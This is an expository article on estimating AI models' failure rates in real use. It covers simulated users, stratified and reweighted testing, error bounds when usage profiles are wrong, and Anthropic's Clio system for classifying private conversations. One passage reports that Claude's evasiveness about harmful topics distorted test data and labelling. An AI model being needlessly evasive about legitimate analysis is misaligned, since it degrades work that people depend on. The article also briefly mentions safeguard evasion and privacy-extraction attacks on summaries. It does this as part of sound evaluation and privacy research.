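Such chains describe traffic, but testers can't run them directly. In the menu example, each transition is a keypress that a computer can make, but a transition from "asks for travel advice" to "asks about visas" only specifies a category, and a person or program still has to write the actual message.

### When the model's replies change the user's behavior

A company that fits a chain to its logs measures how people responded to the old model. If a new model answers more fully, fewer users will need to follow up. Suppose the probability of going from Ask to Ask falls from 0.4 to 0.3 and the probability of ending the session rises to 0.5. The expected visits to Ask then fall from 2.38 to 1.92, and the share of sessions that use a tool falls from 33% to 29%, even though each message is as likely as before to lead to a tool.

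Tennenholtz and colleagues collected conversations between people and shoe-selling assistants that replied in different styles. People refined their requests step by step in 41.3% of cases with a very terse assistant and 31.7% with a wordy expert. A new version of ordinary software can also change what users do, but an AI model's replies are part of nearly every input that follows.

### Simulated users

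A simulated user is a program, usually a language model, that writes the user's side of a conversation. Unlike a Markov chain of categories, it can write actual messages and respond to a model that no real user has tried.

Some simulated users have an explicit state. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), the state consists of the user's task and its details, and it changes through three kinds of transition. For example, a user looking for a restaurant in New York may reveal that it must be vegan, change the location to Brooklyn, or switch to booking a table. This lets testers control precisely what the user discloses and when.

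More often, developers instruct an assistant model to play a user. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, found that assistants do this badly. They seldom ended conversations, and they slipped back into the assistant's role in 20% to 60% of tests of whether they would stay in the user's role. The researchers instead trained a model, UserLM-8b, on 343,951 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. It predicts the user's next message from the conversation so far and a general statement of the user's goal, and it can end the conversation.

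OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 74.6% on math and programming tasks when another copy of GPT-4o simulated the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The experiment had no real people attempting the same tasks, so the lower score may not be the more accurate one. UserLM-8b also added demands, such as a particular name for a function, that may have made the tasks harder than real users would.

Tennenholtz and colleagues compared several simulated users with the real users in WildChat.

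| User | Turns per conversation | Highly detailed requests | Step-by-step refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 4.31 | 11.5% | 48.4% |
| Trained on conversations, with no further guidance | 3.55 | 11.3% | 32.3% |
| Instructed with a summary of a real conversation | 8.62 | 41.2% | 17.8% |
| The same, with a length limit | 4.45 | 38.2% | 19.5% |
| Trained to update the user's state of mind at each turn | 4.78 | 21.1% | 30.2% |

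The length limit corrected the number of turns but hardly changed what the simulated users wrote. None of them refined their requests nearly as often as real people do, so tests with any of them would under-represent this common kind of conversation.

Two further studies used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles airline and retail customers. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the simulated customers with people and kept the agent and scoring the same, to measure how much the two kinds of customer differ. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people.

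A simulated user can also inherit the faults of the assistant in its training data. Tennenholtz and colleagues give the example of a shop assistant that recommends one of two items. Customers buy the better item 80% of the time and the worse one 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a sale. Developers often label each recorded conversation with its outcome and train the simulated user to act out the label. If the new assistant always recommends the better item, 80% of real customers buy, but only half of the simulated customers do.

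The same thing happened in the shoe-shopping experiment. The researchers trained simulated users on conversations with nine assistants and tested them with four others. With the terse assistant, simulated users trained in the standard way wrote 25.4 words per turn, compared with 11.7 for real people, and expressed negative feelings about twice as often. The gap nearly disappeared when the researchers gave the simulated user the assistant's instructions and had it update its state turn by turn using only what had happened so far. It then wrote 11.8 words per turn. This is encouraging for testing an unreleased model, but the experiment covered only shoe shopping, where conversations vary much less than with a general-purpose chatbot.

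*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that assistants trained with a simulated user based on human conversations were better at continuing real conversations than those trained with role-playing models. But according to *UserProxyBench* (2026), a simulated user that follows its instructions faithfully may under-represent certain dialects, accessibility needs or hostile behavior.

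Even a perfectly realistic simulated user would not supply an operational profile. UserLM-8b needs a goal for each conversation, and testers must decide how often each goal occurs. If they choose every goal equally often, they repeat the mistake of the tester who tried every function of the word processor equally often. Testers can avoid that choice by sampling recorded conversations, as in deployment simulation. However, they can use the recorded user's messages only up to the new model's first reply, because the real user never saw that reply.

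## From test results to a failure rate, and what a wrong profile does to it

Whether testers take their cases from a table of operations, a Markov chain or recorded conversations, they end up with a list of passes and failures. If they drew the cases at random from the operational profile, the share of tests that failed is an estimate of the failure rate in use. Its standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, is

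√[q(1 − q) / n]

where q is the true failure rate and n is the number of independent tests. The accountants who used the word processor met 22.7 failures per 10,000 uses. A tester who draws 10,000 of their uses at random will typically get an estimate within about 4.8 of that figure. When failures are rare, the relative error depends almost entirely on how many of them the tester sees. Ten failures leave the estimate uncertain by about a third, and a hundred by about a tenth. If N tests produce no failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/N.

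Tests cost money, especially when people have to judge the responses, so testers look for ways to learn more from the same number.

### Estimating each stratum separately

A tester who knows each stratum's share of use can measure the failure rates one stratum at a time and combine them:

estimated failure rate in use = Σ p(h) · f(h) / n(h)

The sum runs over the strata. Here p(h) is stratum h's share of use, n(h) is the number of tests it received and f(h) is the number of those tests that failed. Because the shares come from the profile and the tests are needed only to estimate the failure rates, the tester can choose how many tests each stratum gets. The standard error is √[Σ p(h)² · q(h)(1 − q(h)) / n(h)], where q(h) is the stratum's true failure rate.

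In proportional sampling, each stratum's share of the tests equals its share of use. For the accountants, 10,000 tests then include exactly 1,000 spreadsheet imports, whereas a purely random draw might include 970 or 1,030. This removes one source of chance variation, but that source is small when failures are rare. For the accountants, it improves precision about as much as 160 extra tests would.

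Uneven sampling can do much better. The standard error is smallest when n(h) is proportional to p(h) · √[q(h)(1 − q(h))], a rule called Neyman allocation. Under this rule, the tester would run 51% of the accountants' tests on importing, 26% on editing and 23% on printing. The standard error would fall from 4.8 to 2.7 per 10,000, which would otherwise take three times as many tests.

The rule depends on the failure rates that the tests are meant to measure. Testers can start from the rates of an earlier release or a small pilot, but a bad guess can put the estimate far off. A tester who assumed that editing never fails, and so skipped it, would understate the accountants' failure rate by 3% and the novelists' by 58%.

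### Reweighting tests from a different distribution

Often the tests already exist and came from a distribution other than the operational profile. Testers can still use them by weighting each result by w(x) = p(x) / t(x), where p(x) is the probability of input x in use and t(x) is its probability in the tests. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed tests divided by the number of tests.

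Testing each function of the word processor equally often gave a failure rate of about 70 per 10,000, which was wrong for everybody. Suppose the tester ran 3,000 tests of each function.

| Operation | Expected failures in 3,000 tests | Weight for accountants | Weight for novelists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing text | 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.85 |
| Printing | 3 | 0.6 | 0.147 |
| Importing a spreadsheet | 60 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
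| **Expected estimate per 10,000 uses** | **70 (unweighted)** | **22.7** | **1.6** |

One set of tests now gives the right answer, on average, for both groups. If usage changes but the software doesn't, the tester can recalculate the weights without repeating the tests, even for a profile nobody had in mind when they ran. Wohlin's *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing* proposes a method with this aim for software whose users change their behavior or whose makers add new services.

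Large weights make the estimate erratic. A single editing failure adds 3.2 per 10,000 to the novelists' estimate, twice their true failure rate of 1.6. There is a 74% chance that 3,000 editing tests produce no failures, in which case the estimate is about 0.7. With one editing failure it is about 3.9. The tester is therefore likely to see an estimate well below or well above the true rate. The 9,000 tests estimate the novelists' rate only about as precisely as 5,300 tests drawn from the novelists' own profile would. They estimate the accountants' rate about as precisely as 23,800 tests drawn from the accountants' profile, because equal testing happens to run more tests on the function that causes most of the accountants' failures than that profile would.

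Weights can become far larger for AI models. If ordinary conversation is 90% of a chatbot's traffic but 1% of a developer's safety tests, each ordinary test has a weight of 90. In a set of 10,000 tests, one failure on an ordinary test would then raise the estimated failure rate by 0.9 percentage points.

Reweighting corrects each stratum's share of the total, but it doesn't make the test cases within a stratum representative of real use. A developer might know exactly what share of users ask questions about documents but measure the failure rate on school reading exercises. The stratum's weight would be right, but its failure rate may be wrong, because users' documents include contracts, scanned letters and badly formatted tables.

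Some testers sample cases unevenly so that the same tests can both find failures and estimate the failure rate. *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of choosing cases for DistilBERT, a small, older language model used here to classify texts as positive or negative. Six of the methods used the model's confidence in its answers, or a related measure of uncertainty, to predict where it might be wrong. With 200 tests from a set of 50,000 movie reviews, simple random sampling found about 22 failures, as expected at the model's 89% accuracy. A stratified method guided by confidence found 79, but its accuracy estimates were worse than those of most other methods, while those from simple random sampling were among the best. This is probably because the stratified method used so many tests on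 difficult reviews that few were left for the easy majority, whose results carry the most weight in the estimate. An adaptive method called DeepEST found 76 failures and estimated accuracy better than the stratified method did.

This result may not transfer directly to chatbots. A classifier outputs a probability for its answer, which testers can use to find risky inputs, but a long reply has no single equivalent. Testers would need another way to tell which conversations are risky.

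### Many prompts or many responses

Because an AI model can respond differently to the same prompt, testers must also decide how many responses to generate for each one. A budget of 10,000 responses could cover 10,000 prompts once or 100 prompts a hundred times. If the prompts come from the operational profile, both designs give the right failure rate on average, but the design with more prompts gives a more precise estimate.

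The estimate varies partly because prompts differ in how likely they are to elicit a failure, and partly because responses to the same prompt differ. Extra responses to a prompt average out only the differences between responses. Let ρ be the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. With n responses in all and k responses per prompt, the variance of the estimate is

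[q(1 − q) / n] · [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

This is smallest when k is 1. If every prompt were equally likely to elicit a failure, ρ would be 0 and the choice of k would not matter. If each prompt either always or never elicited a failure, ρ would be 1 and repeated responses would add no information.

Suppose that one prompt in 200 elicits a harmful answer 20% of the time and the others never do. The failure rate is then 10 per 10,000 and ρ is about 0.2. Testing 10,000 prompts once each gives a standard error of 3.2 per 10,000. Testing 100 prompts 100 times each gives a standard error of 14 per 10,000, which is larger than the failure rate. There is also a 61% chance that none of the 100 prompts is vulnerable. The tester would then see 10,000 harmless responses and might use the 3/N rule to claim a failure rate below 3 per 10,000, when the true rate is more than three times as high. The rule assumes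 independent tests, but responses to the same prompt are not independent evidence about the prompts other users will send.

The same formula applies to several messages from one conversation or one user. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe a report for Anthropic in which Miller corrects the standard errors of AI evaluations when questions come in related groups.

Collecting several responses per prompt can be cheaper than collecting one when obtaining a prompt costs much more than generating and grading a response. The best number of responses per prompt is then √[c · (1 − ρ) / ρ], where c is the cost of a prompt divided by the cost of a response. In the example, if a prompt costs ten times as much as a response, the best number is about six. A developer with millions of recorded conversations can obtain another prompt almost for free, so one response per prompt is usually best.

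Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, argues for testing the same prompts repeatedly. The study took about 90 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024, five from each of 18 risk categories, and compared a conventional evaluation with three responses per prompt to tests with many more. Models with similar scores in the conventional evaluation had substantially different failure rates under repetition. Part of the difference may come from temperature. The conventional evaluation used a temperature of zero, which makes responses as predictable as possible, while the repeated tests also used higher temperatures.

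Repeating a prompt is the right way to find out how often it elicits a failure. That matters when thousands of people send the same request, or when an AI agent retries a step until something works. But 90 prompts split equally among risk categories don't represent what users ask, so no amount of repetition can produce a failure rate in use.

### Sharing evidence between kinds of task

Dividing use finely leaves many strata with only a few tests each. HIP-LLM, the method Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues used for the GPT-4o reading-comprehension results, addresses this by using results from one stratum to inform the estimates for similar strata. It places the model at the top of a hierarchy, with domains such as coding and reasoning below it and subdomains below those. A good result in Python programming raises the estimate of how well the model programs in C++, because the two probably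 draw on shared abilities. Results in coding don't change the estimate for legal questions. The researchers acknowledge that real abilities overlap in more complicated ways, and suggest grouping domains under a common domain if they seem related.

HIP-LLM is a Bayesian method, so it combines test results with prior beliefs. One can think of a prior belief about a success rate as a number of imaginary earlier tests. Suppose a coin lands heads three times in ten flips. Someone whose prior belief is worth two heads and two tails would estimate the chance of heads at 5/14, or 0.36. Choosing two and two over similar numbers is hard to defend, so HIP-LLM uses ranges. If the imaginary heads and tails can each range from one to three, the estimate lies between 4/14 and 6/14, or 0.29 and 0.43.

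In the full method, the assessor starts with prior beliefs about the average success rate in a domain and how closely its subdomains cluster around that average. For example, an assessor might believe that a model succeeds on 80% to 90% of reasoning tasks, with as much confidence as 30 to 100 earlier observations would give. The method then produces a range of possible success rates, which narrows as tests accumulate. In a simulation with 19,000 tests, the central estimates differed by at most 0.13 percentage points.

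HIP-LLM combines subdomain results into domain results, and those into an overall success rate, weighting them by the operational profile. It can then estimate the model's reliability over a given number of future tasks. This estimate assumes that the tasks are independent, so HIP-LLM covers only tasks that each start in a new session. A long agent run qualifies only if the whole run counts as one task.

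The researchers had no usage data, so they used the sizes of four public benchmarks as a stand-in profile. This gave reading comprehension a weight of 85% and coding 15%, because the reading benchmarks contain more questions. They use these weights to demonstrate the method and warn against using them for a real deployment. By the benchmark scores in the paper, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed on about 81% of tasks with these weights and about 54% with the two weights swapped.

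The paper's sensitivity test varied the weight of RACE-H, a set of high-school reading questions, against BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Raising the weight of RACE-H from 0.10 to 0.90 lowers GPT-4o's score from 87% to 59%, as already described, but lowers Claude Sonnet 4.5's only from about 89% to 85%, because Claude scored 90% on BoolQ and 84% on RACE-H. Elsewhere the paper ranks GPT-4o second of four on RACE-H, which is inconsistent with its score of 55.2%. The arithmetic holds either way, but the test is poor evidence that GPT-4o performed so unevenly on the two sets.

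In a simulation in the same paper, however, wrong profiles did little harm. The simulation set the true success rate at 58.6% and compared estimates made with the true profile, with a profile whose weights were off by up to 20%, and with weights proportional to the sizes of the data sets. With 1,900 tests, a simple Bayesian estimate was wrong by 0.8, 1.2 and 1.3 percentage points respectively. With 19,000 tests, the true profile did slightly worse than the other two. All these errors are about as small as chance alone would produce.

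### How large an error a wrong profile can cause

A short derivation shows when a wrong profile matters. Let p(h) be the true share of stratum h and p̂(h) the share that the tester assumed. If the tester knows the failure rates q(h), the error in the overall rate is

error = Σ [p̂(h) − p(h)] · q(h)

Both sets of shares add up to 1, so whatever the tester has added to some strata must have come from others. The total amount moved is the total variation distance, D, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. In the worst case, all of it moves from the stratum with the lowest failure rate to the one with the highest, or the reverse. The error is therefore at most

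D · (highest q(h) − lowest q(h))

Between the two extreme weightings of the reading benchmarks, D is 0.8. GPT-4o's two failure rates differ by 35.7 percentage points, so its overall rate changes by 0.8 × 35.7, or 28.6 points. Claude's differ by 6 points, so its rate changes by 4.8. The actual error always equals the limit when there are two strata, but is usually smaller when there are more. For example, the novelists' and accountants' profiles are 0.25 apart, and the word processor's failure rates differ by up to 199 per 10,000. The limit is therefore 0.25 × 199, or about 50 per 10,000, but the two groups' failure rates differ by only 21 per 10,000.

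A model that failed equally often in every kind of use would have the same failure rate under any profile. So testers who can't improve the profile can still learn how much the profile matters by measuring how much failure rates vary between kinds of use.

For rare failures, an error that looks tiny in absolute terms can be large in relative terms. Suppose a category with 1% of use fails once in 1,000 times and everything else fails once in 100,000. The overall failure rate is

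0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.00001 = 0.0000199

or about 2 per 100,000. If the category's share rises to 5%, the rate becomes

0.05 × 0.001 + 0.95 × 0.00001 = 0.0000595

or about 6 per 100,000. Only 4% of use has moved, and no part of the model has become less reliable, but the failure rate has tripled. A developer who forecast the old rate would have a multiplicative error of 3.

The relative error is also limited, since the true rate can be at most the estimate times the largest ratio p(h) / p̂(h) in any stratum. In this example the ratio is 5 for the small category, but the rate only triples because half of the original failures came from elsewhere. For rare failures, the small shares therefore need to be accurate in relative terms. Mistaking a 1% share for 1.2% changes the overall rate by 10%. If the developer estimates the share from 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, chance causes an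 error of about half that size. Sorting conversations into the wrong categories or using old data could easily cause a much larger error.

Software engineers began to study this sensitivity soon after operational profiles came into use. Musa (1994) examined its effect on failure rates in the field in *Sensitivity of field failure intensity to operational profile errors*. In *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, Chen, Mathur and Rego generated random graphs to represent programs and introduced errors into the programs' operational profiles. They then applied four reliability growth models, which estimate a program's reliability from the pattern of failures as testers find and repair faults. The error in the estimates grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile.

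In the formula above, by contrast, doubling every error in the shares exactly doubles the error in the overall failure rate. The difference probably arises because the formula treats the individual failure rates as known. In a project that repairs faults during testing, a wrong profile also leads testers to find and repair the wrong faults, so it affects the failure rates as well as the shares. The same could happen to an AI developer who chooses training examples from the failures that usage testing finds.

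### Use that no test covers

The estimator has no failure rate for a stratum without tests. Suppose a share u of use lies outside the tests, and the tested part fails at a rate r. The failure rate in use must then lie between

(1 − u) · r and (1 − u) · r + u

because the untested part could always succeed or always fail. With 1% of use untested and a rate of 2 per 100,000 in the rest, the upper limit is about 1%, or 500 times the rate in the tests. No number of additional tests on the other 99% can lower it much. To support a claim of one failure in 10,000 without any assumption about the untested part, the tests would have to cover at least 99.99% of use.

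Assumptions can narrow the range. If the developer has good reason to think that untested use fails no more than once in 1,000 times, the limit falls to about 3 per 100,000. That reason has to come from outside the tests, such as from a similar product or an earlier model.

This limit applies only to use that could not have been sampled, such as conversations a company doesn't record. A random sample of all traffic will also miss many unusual requests, but each had a chance of being included, so the 3/N rule already accounts for them.

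### When the tests found no failures

If a test finds no failures, reweighting the results to any profile leaves the estimated failure rate at zero, because every weight multiplies zero. The profile still affects the upper limit on the failure rate that the tests can support.

*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) adjusts the limit on the failure rate according to how often each part of the program's code runs. The method assumes that a fault is equally likely in any line, and that a faulty segment causes failures in proportion to how often it runs. If a segment runs ten times as often in use as in testing, its contribution to the limit rises tenfold. In the paper's example, a small program has a shared first segment and two branches, all of equal length. If testers send 99% of the tests down one branch and users then divide evenly between the two, the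 limit rises 17-fold. If testers divide the tests evenly, the limit stays the same however users behave. An AI model has no such branches to count, since every request runs through the same network.

Kinds of use carry over to AI models more easily than branches of code do. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, divide the demands on a system into classes. In their example, software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, each class is a kind of incident. At the Sizewell B power station in Britain, engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands on the protection system to support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The usual calculation assumes that the tests and real incidents have the same distribution, but real incidents are too rare to be sure of this.

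If N tests from the correct profile find no failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/N. When the test profile differs from real use, Bishop and Povyakalo show that the limit becomes at most 3S/N, where S is the largest ratio, over all classes, between a class's share of use and its share of the tests. The effective number of tests falls from N to N/S, as if the tester had kept every test of the most under-tested class and discarded tests of the others until the remaining mixture matched real use. If a class that occurs in use had no tests, S would be infinite, and the method would count that class as failing every time.

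They illustrate this with 3,000 tests in five classes, one of which received only six tests (0.2%). They then suppose the true shares may differ from the expected ones by up to ten percentage points.

| Tests | Use | Limit on failures per 1,000 demands |
|---|---|---|
| The original 3,000 | Same shares as in the tests | 1.0 |
| The original 3,000 | Rarest class rises from 0.2% to 10.2% | 40 |
| 300 more for the rarest class | Worst case within ten points | 2.2 |
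| 300 more for every class | Worst case within ten points | 1.0 |

The limit rises 40-fold in the second row because a tenth of real use now falls in a class with only six tests, too few to rule out a 39% failure rate there. A simpler formula by Ehrenberger would give a dangerously low limit of about 2 per 1,000. Adding 300 tests to the rarest class, a tenth of the original total, removes most of the problem. The weakest point is then a class with 234 tests, whose share of real use could more than double.

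Bishop and Povyakalo's general rule is to add N · Δp tests to each class whose share might be higher than expected by Δp. The extra tests protect against errors in the expected profile, but they don't lower the limit if that profile turns out to be right. Protecting against small errors in rare classes takes relatively few tests. Giving each of fifty rare classes at least five tests requires no more than 250 extra tests, compared with the 4,600 needed to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 with 99% confidence.

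A general-purpose AI model needs more extra tests because any one of many categories might grow. A developer with 100,000 failure-free tests in 100 categories, who wants the limit to hold if any category's share rises by one percentage point, needs 1,000 extra tests in each, which doubles the total. Even then, the limit holds only if the tests within each category resemble what users will ask for and the growth is in categories the developer has already identified.

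## Estimating AI usage from private conversations

To weight failure rates by use, a tester must know each stratum's share of use. For a deployed AI model, that information is in the provider's conversation records, which also contain users' personal and business information. Having employees read the records would raise privacy problems and expose them to distressing content, and the largest services receive millions of messages a day. Providers instead have a language model read the conversations, and analysts see only totals and general descriptions.

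### How Clio sorts conversations

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an influential system of this kind, *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), which has four processing steps.

First, a small, cheap model answers a fixed set of questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done or what language they are using. Anthropic calls each question a facet. An ordinary program can compute some facets, such as the number of turns.

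Next, Clio groups similar answers. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then starts with a chosen number of central points, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its answers, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. This can produce thousands of groups, or clusters. Because Clio groups the answers and not the conversations themselves, the question determines which conversations count as similar. A question about the topic groups conversations by topic, and one about how the user writes prompts groups them by style.

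In the third step, a stronger model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and short description for it. Finally, Claude arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen broad categories and open any one to see narrower ones.

Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the hierarchy with conversations from the public WildChat collection. One user asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a language model. Clio put the request in a cluster about developing language models, then in a wider one about machine learning, and finally in the top-level category "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". Another user's request for everyday concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real" ended up in the same category. A tester who used only the top level would have to assume a single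 failure rate for philosophy and programming.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that Clio costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, or about a twentieth of a cent each. The first step accounts for $45 of this because it is the only one in which a model reads every conversation. They assume an average conversation of 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments). At the same prices, a coding session of 100,000 tokens would cost about 2.5 cents, more than 50 times as much.

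### The four privacy layers

Clio has four safeguards against revealing private information:

1. The model that answers the questions has instructions to leave out private details.
2. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
3. The model that describes the clusters also has instructions to leave out private details.
4. Another model checks the descriptions and removes every cluster that still contains private information.

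To test these layers, the researchers had a model rate text from 1 to 5 by how easily a reader could identify someone from it, with lower scores for easier identification. A score of 3, the lowest they accept, means the details narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. About 10% of a sample of 5,000 raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries after the first step. Nearly all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

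The result for descriptions covers fewer than 5,000 cases because each description summarizes a cluster of conversations. At 100 conversations per cluster, the figure used in the cost estimate, the sample makes 50 clusters. By the 3/N rule, finding no private information in 50 descriptions gives 95% confidence only that fewer than about 6% of descriptions contain any. The rating model can also make mistakes, though it classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly.

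Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* tells users that employees get no access to raw conversations. In safety investigations, however, Anthropic drops the minimum cluster sizes and the final check, and a small number of authorized staff can trace clusters back to accounts. In one case they found many accounts working together to produce spam by asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic, though no single conversation broke the rules. Anthropic can therefore examine its own traffic in more detail than it can publish.

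### How accurate the shares are

To check Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had reviewers read 200 real conversations, half of them flagged by safety systems. The reviewers judged 96% of Clio's summaries accurate. The mistakes came mainly from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. Reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to clusters and found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there.

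The second test used 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, which Claude generated from 20 broad topics. Clio summarized and clustered them without knowing the topics, then matched each cluster to one of the 20. It placed 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was above 92% in every language. On a second set covering 18 harmful or unethical topics, accuracy was 84%. The researchers attribute part of the lower accuracy to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which probably affected both the writing of the test conversations and the sorting.

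If 94% of conversations are assigned to the right category, the total variation distance between the estimated and true profiles is at most 0.06, and usually less because some errors cancel. An error this small has little effect on the estimated overall failure rate unless failure rates differ greatly between categories.

Rare categories can be much further off. Suppose that Clio's errors fall evenly on the 19 wrong categories, so that each one receives 0.32% of the conversations that belong elsewhere. A category with a true share of 0.1% would then appear to have 0.41%, four times too much. A tester who knows the error rates can correct for this:

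true share = (observed share − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the proportion of the category's own conversations that Clio labels correctly, and f is the proportion of all other conversations that it wrongly puts in the category. In the example, (0.0041 − 0.0032) / (0.94 − 0.0032) recovers the true share of 0.1%. But the correction is accurate only if the error rates are. If f were 0.40% on real conversations and the tester used the 0.32% measured on artificial ones, the corrected share would be 0.19%, almost twice the true figure.

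There are reasons to expect such a difference. Claude generated the test conversations from a list of distinct topics, and Claude models then sorted them. Real users change the subject, leave things unsaid and make requests that fit none of the listed topics. The manual review used real conversations, but a sample of 200 is too small to measure error rates for rare categories.

The shares also depend on how the provider draws its sample. For some analyses, Tamkin and colleagues sampled whole conversations, which gives short and long ones equal weight. For others, they sampled Claude's responses and kept the latest one from each conversation, which makes long conversations more likely to appear. Suppose 90% of conversations have two responses and the other 10%, all coding sessions, have 18. Coding is then 10% of conversations but half of all responses. A tester needs the 10% figure to estimate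 failures per conversation and the 50% figure to estimate failures per response.

### The 2026 pilot with outside researchers

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports on a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude users. The *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the details. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab studied how people divide work with Claude, and Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab studied how people feel while using it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, saves its users.

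| Group | Sample, April–May 2026 | Clusters Anthropic redacted or removed | Share of conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The researchers wrote the questions, and Claude answered them for every conversation. Anthropic's software counted the answers to multiple-choice questions and clustered the answers to open ones. The researchers received only cluster descriptions and counts. Anthropic could review their work for accuracy and for anything that would compromise user privacy, reveal the company's confidential information, or help people break its usage rules. It had no other control over what they published.

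Anthropic left its Team and Enterprise customers out of the samples, along with API customers, who are developers building their own products on Claude. The Claude Code sample included only consumer users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. A profile built from this data would have no strata for business use. Its programming stratum would describe only users who agreed, and they may differ from those who declined.

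The redactions leave out less data, but do so less randomly. Anthropic shared most clusters that described misuse, but withheld descriptions of how users got around its safeguards. An outside tester who built a profile from the released data would therefore know least about the conversations in which the safeguards had failed.

### Trying to identify users

Before publishing the data, Anthropic gave it to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users. In its threat model, which describes the attacks the release should withstand, Anthropic considers an attacker who might link a named person to a conversation, learn a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, learn something about a small group, or expose an organization's unpublished plans. Anthropic assumes this attacker knows exactly how the system works and can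 use any public information and the best AI models available.

The specialists did not identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated phrases distinctive to that software. Anthropic did not count this as a violation, since nobody could trace the project's use to a person or organization, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially in future studies. That will protect users better but remove more rare uses from any profile built on the results.

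People can sometimes work out small counts even when the system hides them. In Anthropic's example, 70% of the conversations in a cluster of 100 show low frustration and 29% show medium, so the one remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic treats this as a problem only if it leads to one of the four harms.

### When the labels exaggerate

Anthropic also published the advice it gave the researchers on reading the results, and much of it concerns bias in Claude's labels. If a question requires an answer for every conversation, Claude will give one even when the conversation contains no evidence. In Anthropic's example, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running and might decide that a person who asks for book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit still.

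Leaving out "nothing" as a possible answer is most serious when the question is about harm. A researcher who asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, without allowing that answer, will get a fault for every conversation. Anthropic recommends adding the option or first selecting conversations with a separate classifier.

Cluster descriptions also tend to overstate harm. The prompt tells Claude to prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behavior, which helps safety staff find problems but also flags harmless conversations. Claude may label legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". Descriptions tend to reflect the most worrying conversations in a cluster, so a typical conversation may be milder than the title suggests. Anthropic advises against using these clusters to estimate how common a harm is.

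The 2024 accuracy figures come only from questions about topic. Anthropic has not validated questions about Claude's behavior or users' emotions in the same way. A developer could therefore use the topic labels as strata with some confidence, but would need separate evidence before using the misbehavior labels to estimate failure rates.

Even the sizes of topic clusters are unstable. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and small differences in how Claude words its summaries can split one topic into several. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic. To measure how common something is, Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into categories chosen in advance and using the clusters to see what each category contains. This list of categories resembles what Musa called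 a functional profile, except that the analyst writes it after seeing how people use the product.

The pilot also provides evidence that questions that are accurate on one set of conversations may be less accurate on another. The outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. Some questions worked well there but produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, which contains less casual and creative use. Such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the Claude conversations. Anthropic revises questions many times over several weeks for its own studies, but repeating the privacy review for every revision would have made the pilot impractical.

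### What differential privacy guarantees

Clio's safeguards rest on models following instructions and on tests that found no leaks. In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz show how attackers can extract private information from summaries like Clio's. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It limits how much any published result can depend on a single record. A randomized procedure M satisfies it if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ by one record and any set of possible results S,

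P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. The second number, δ (delta), is the small departure allowed from the limit, usually one in a million or less.

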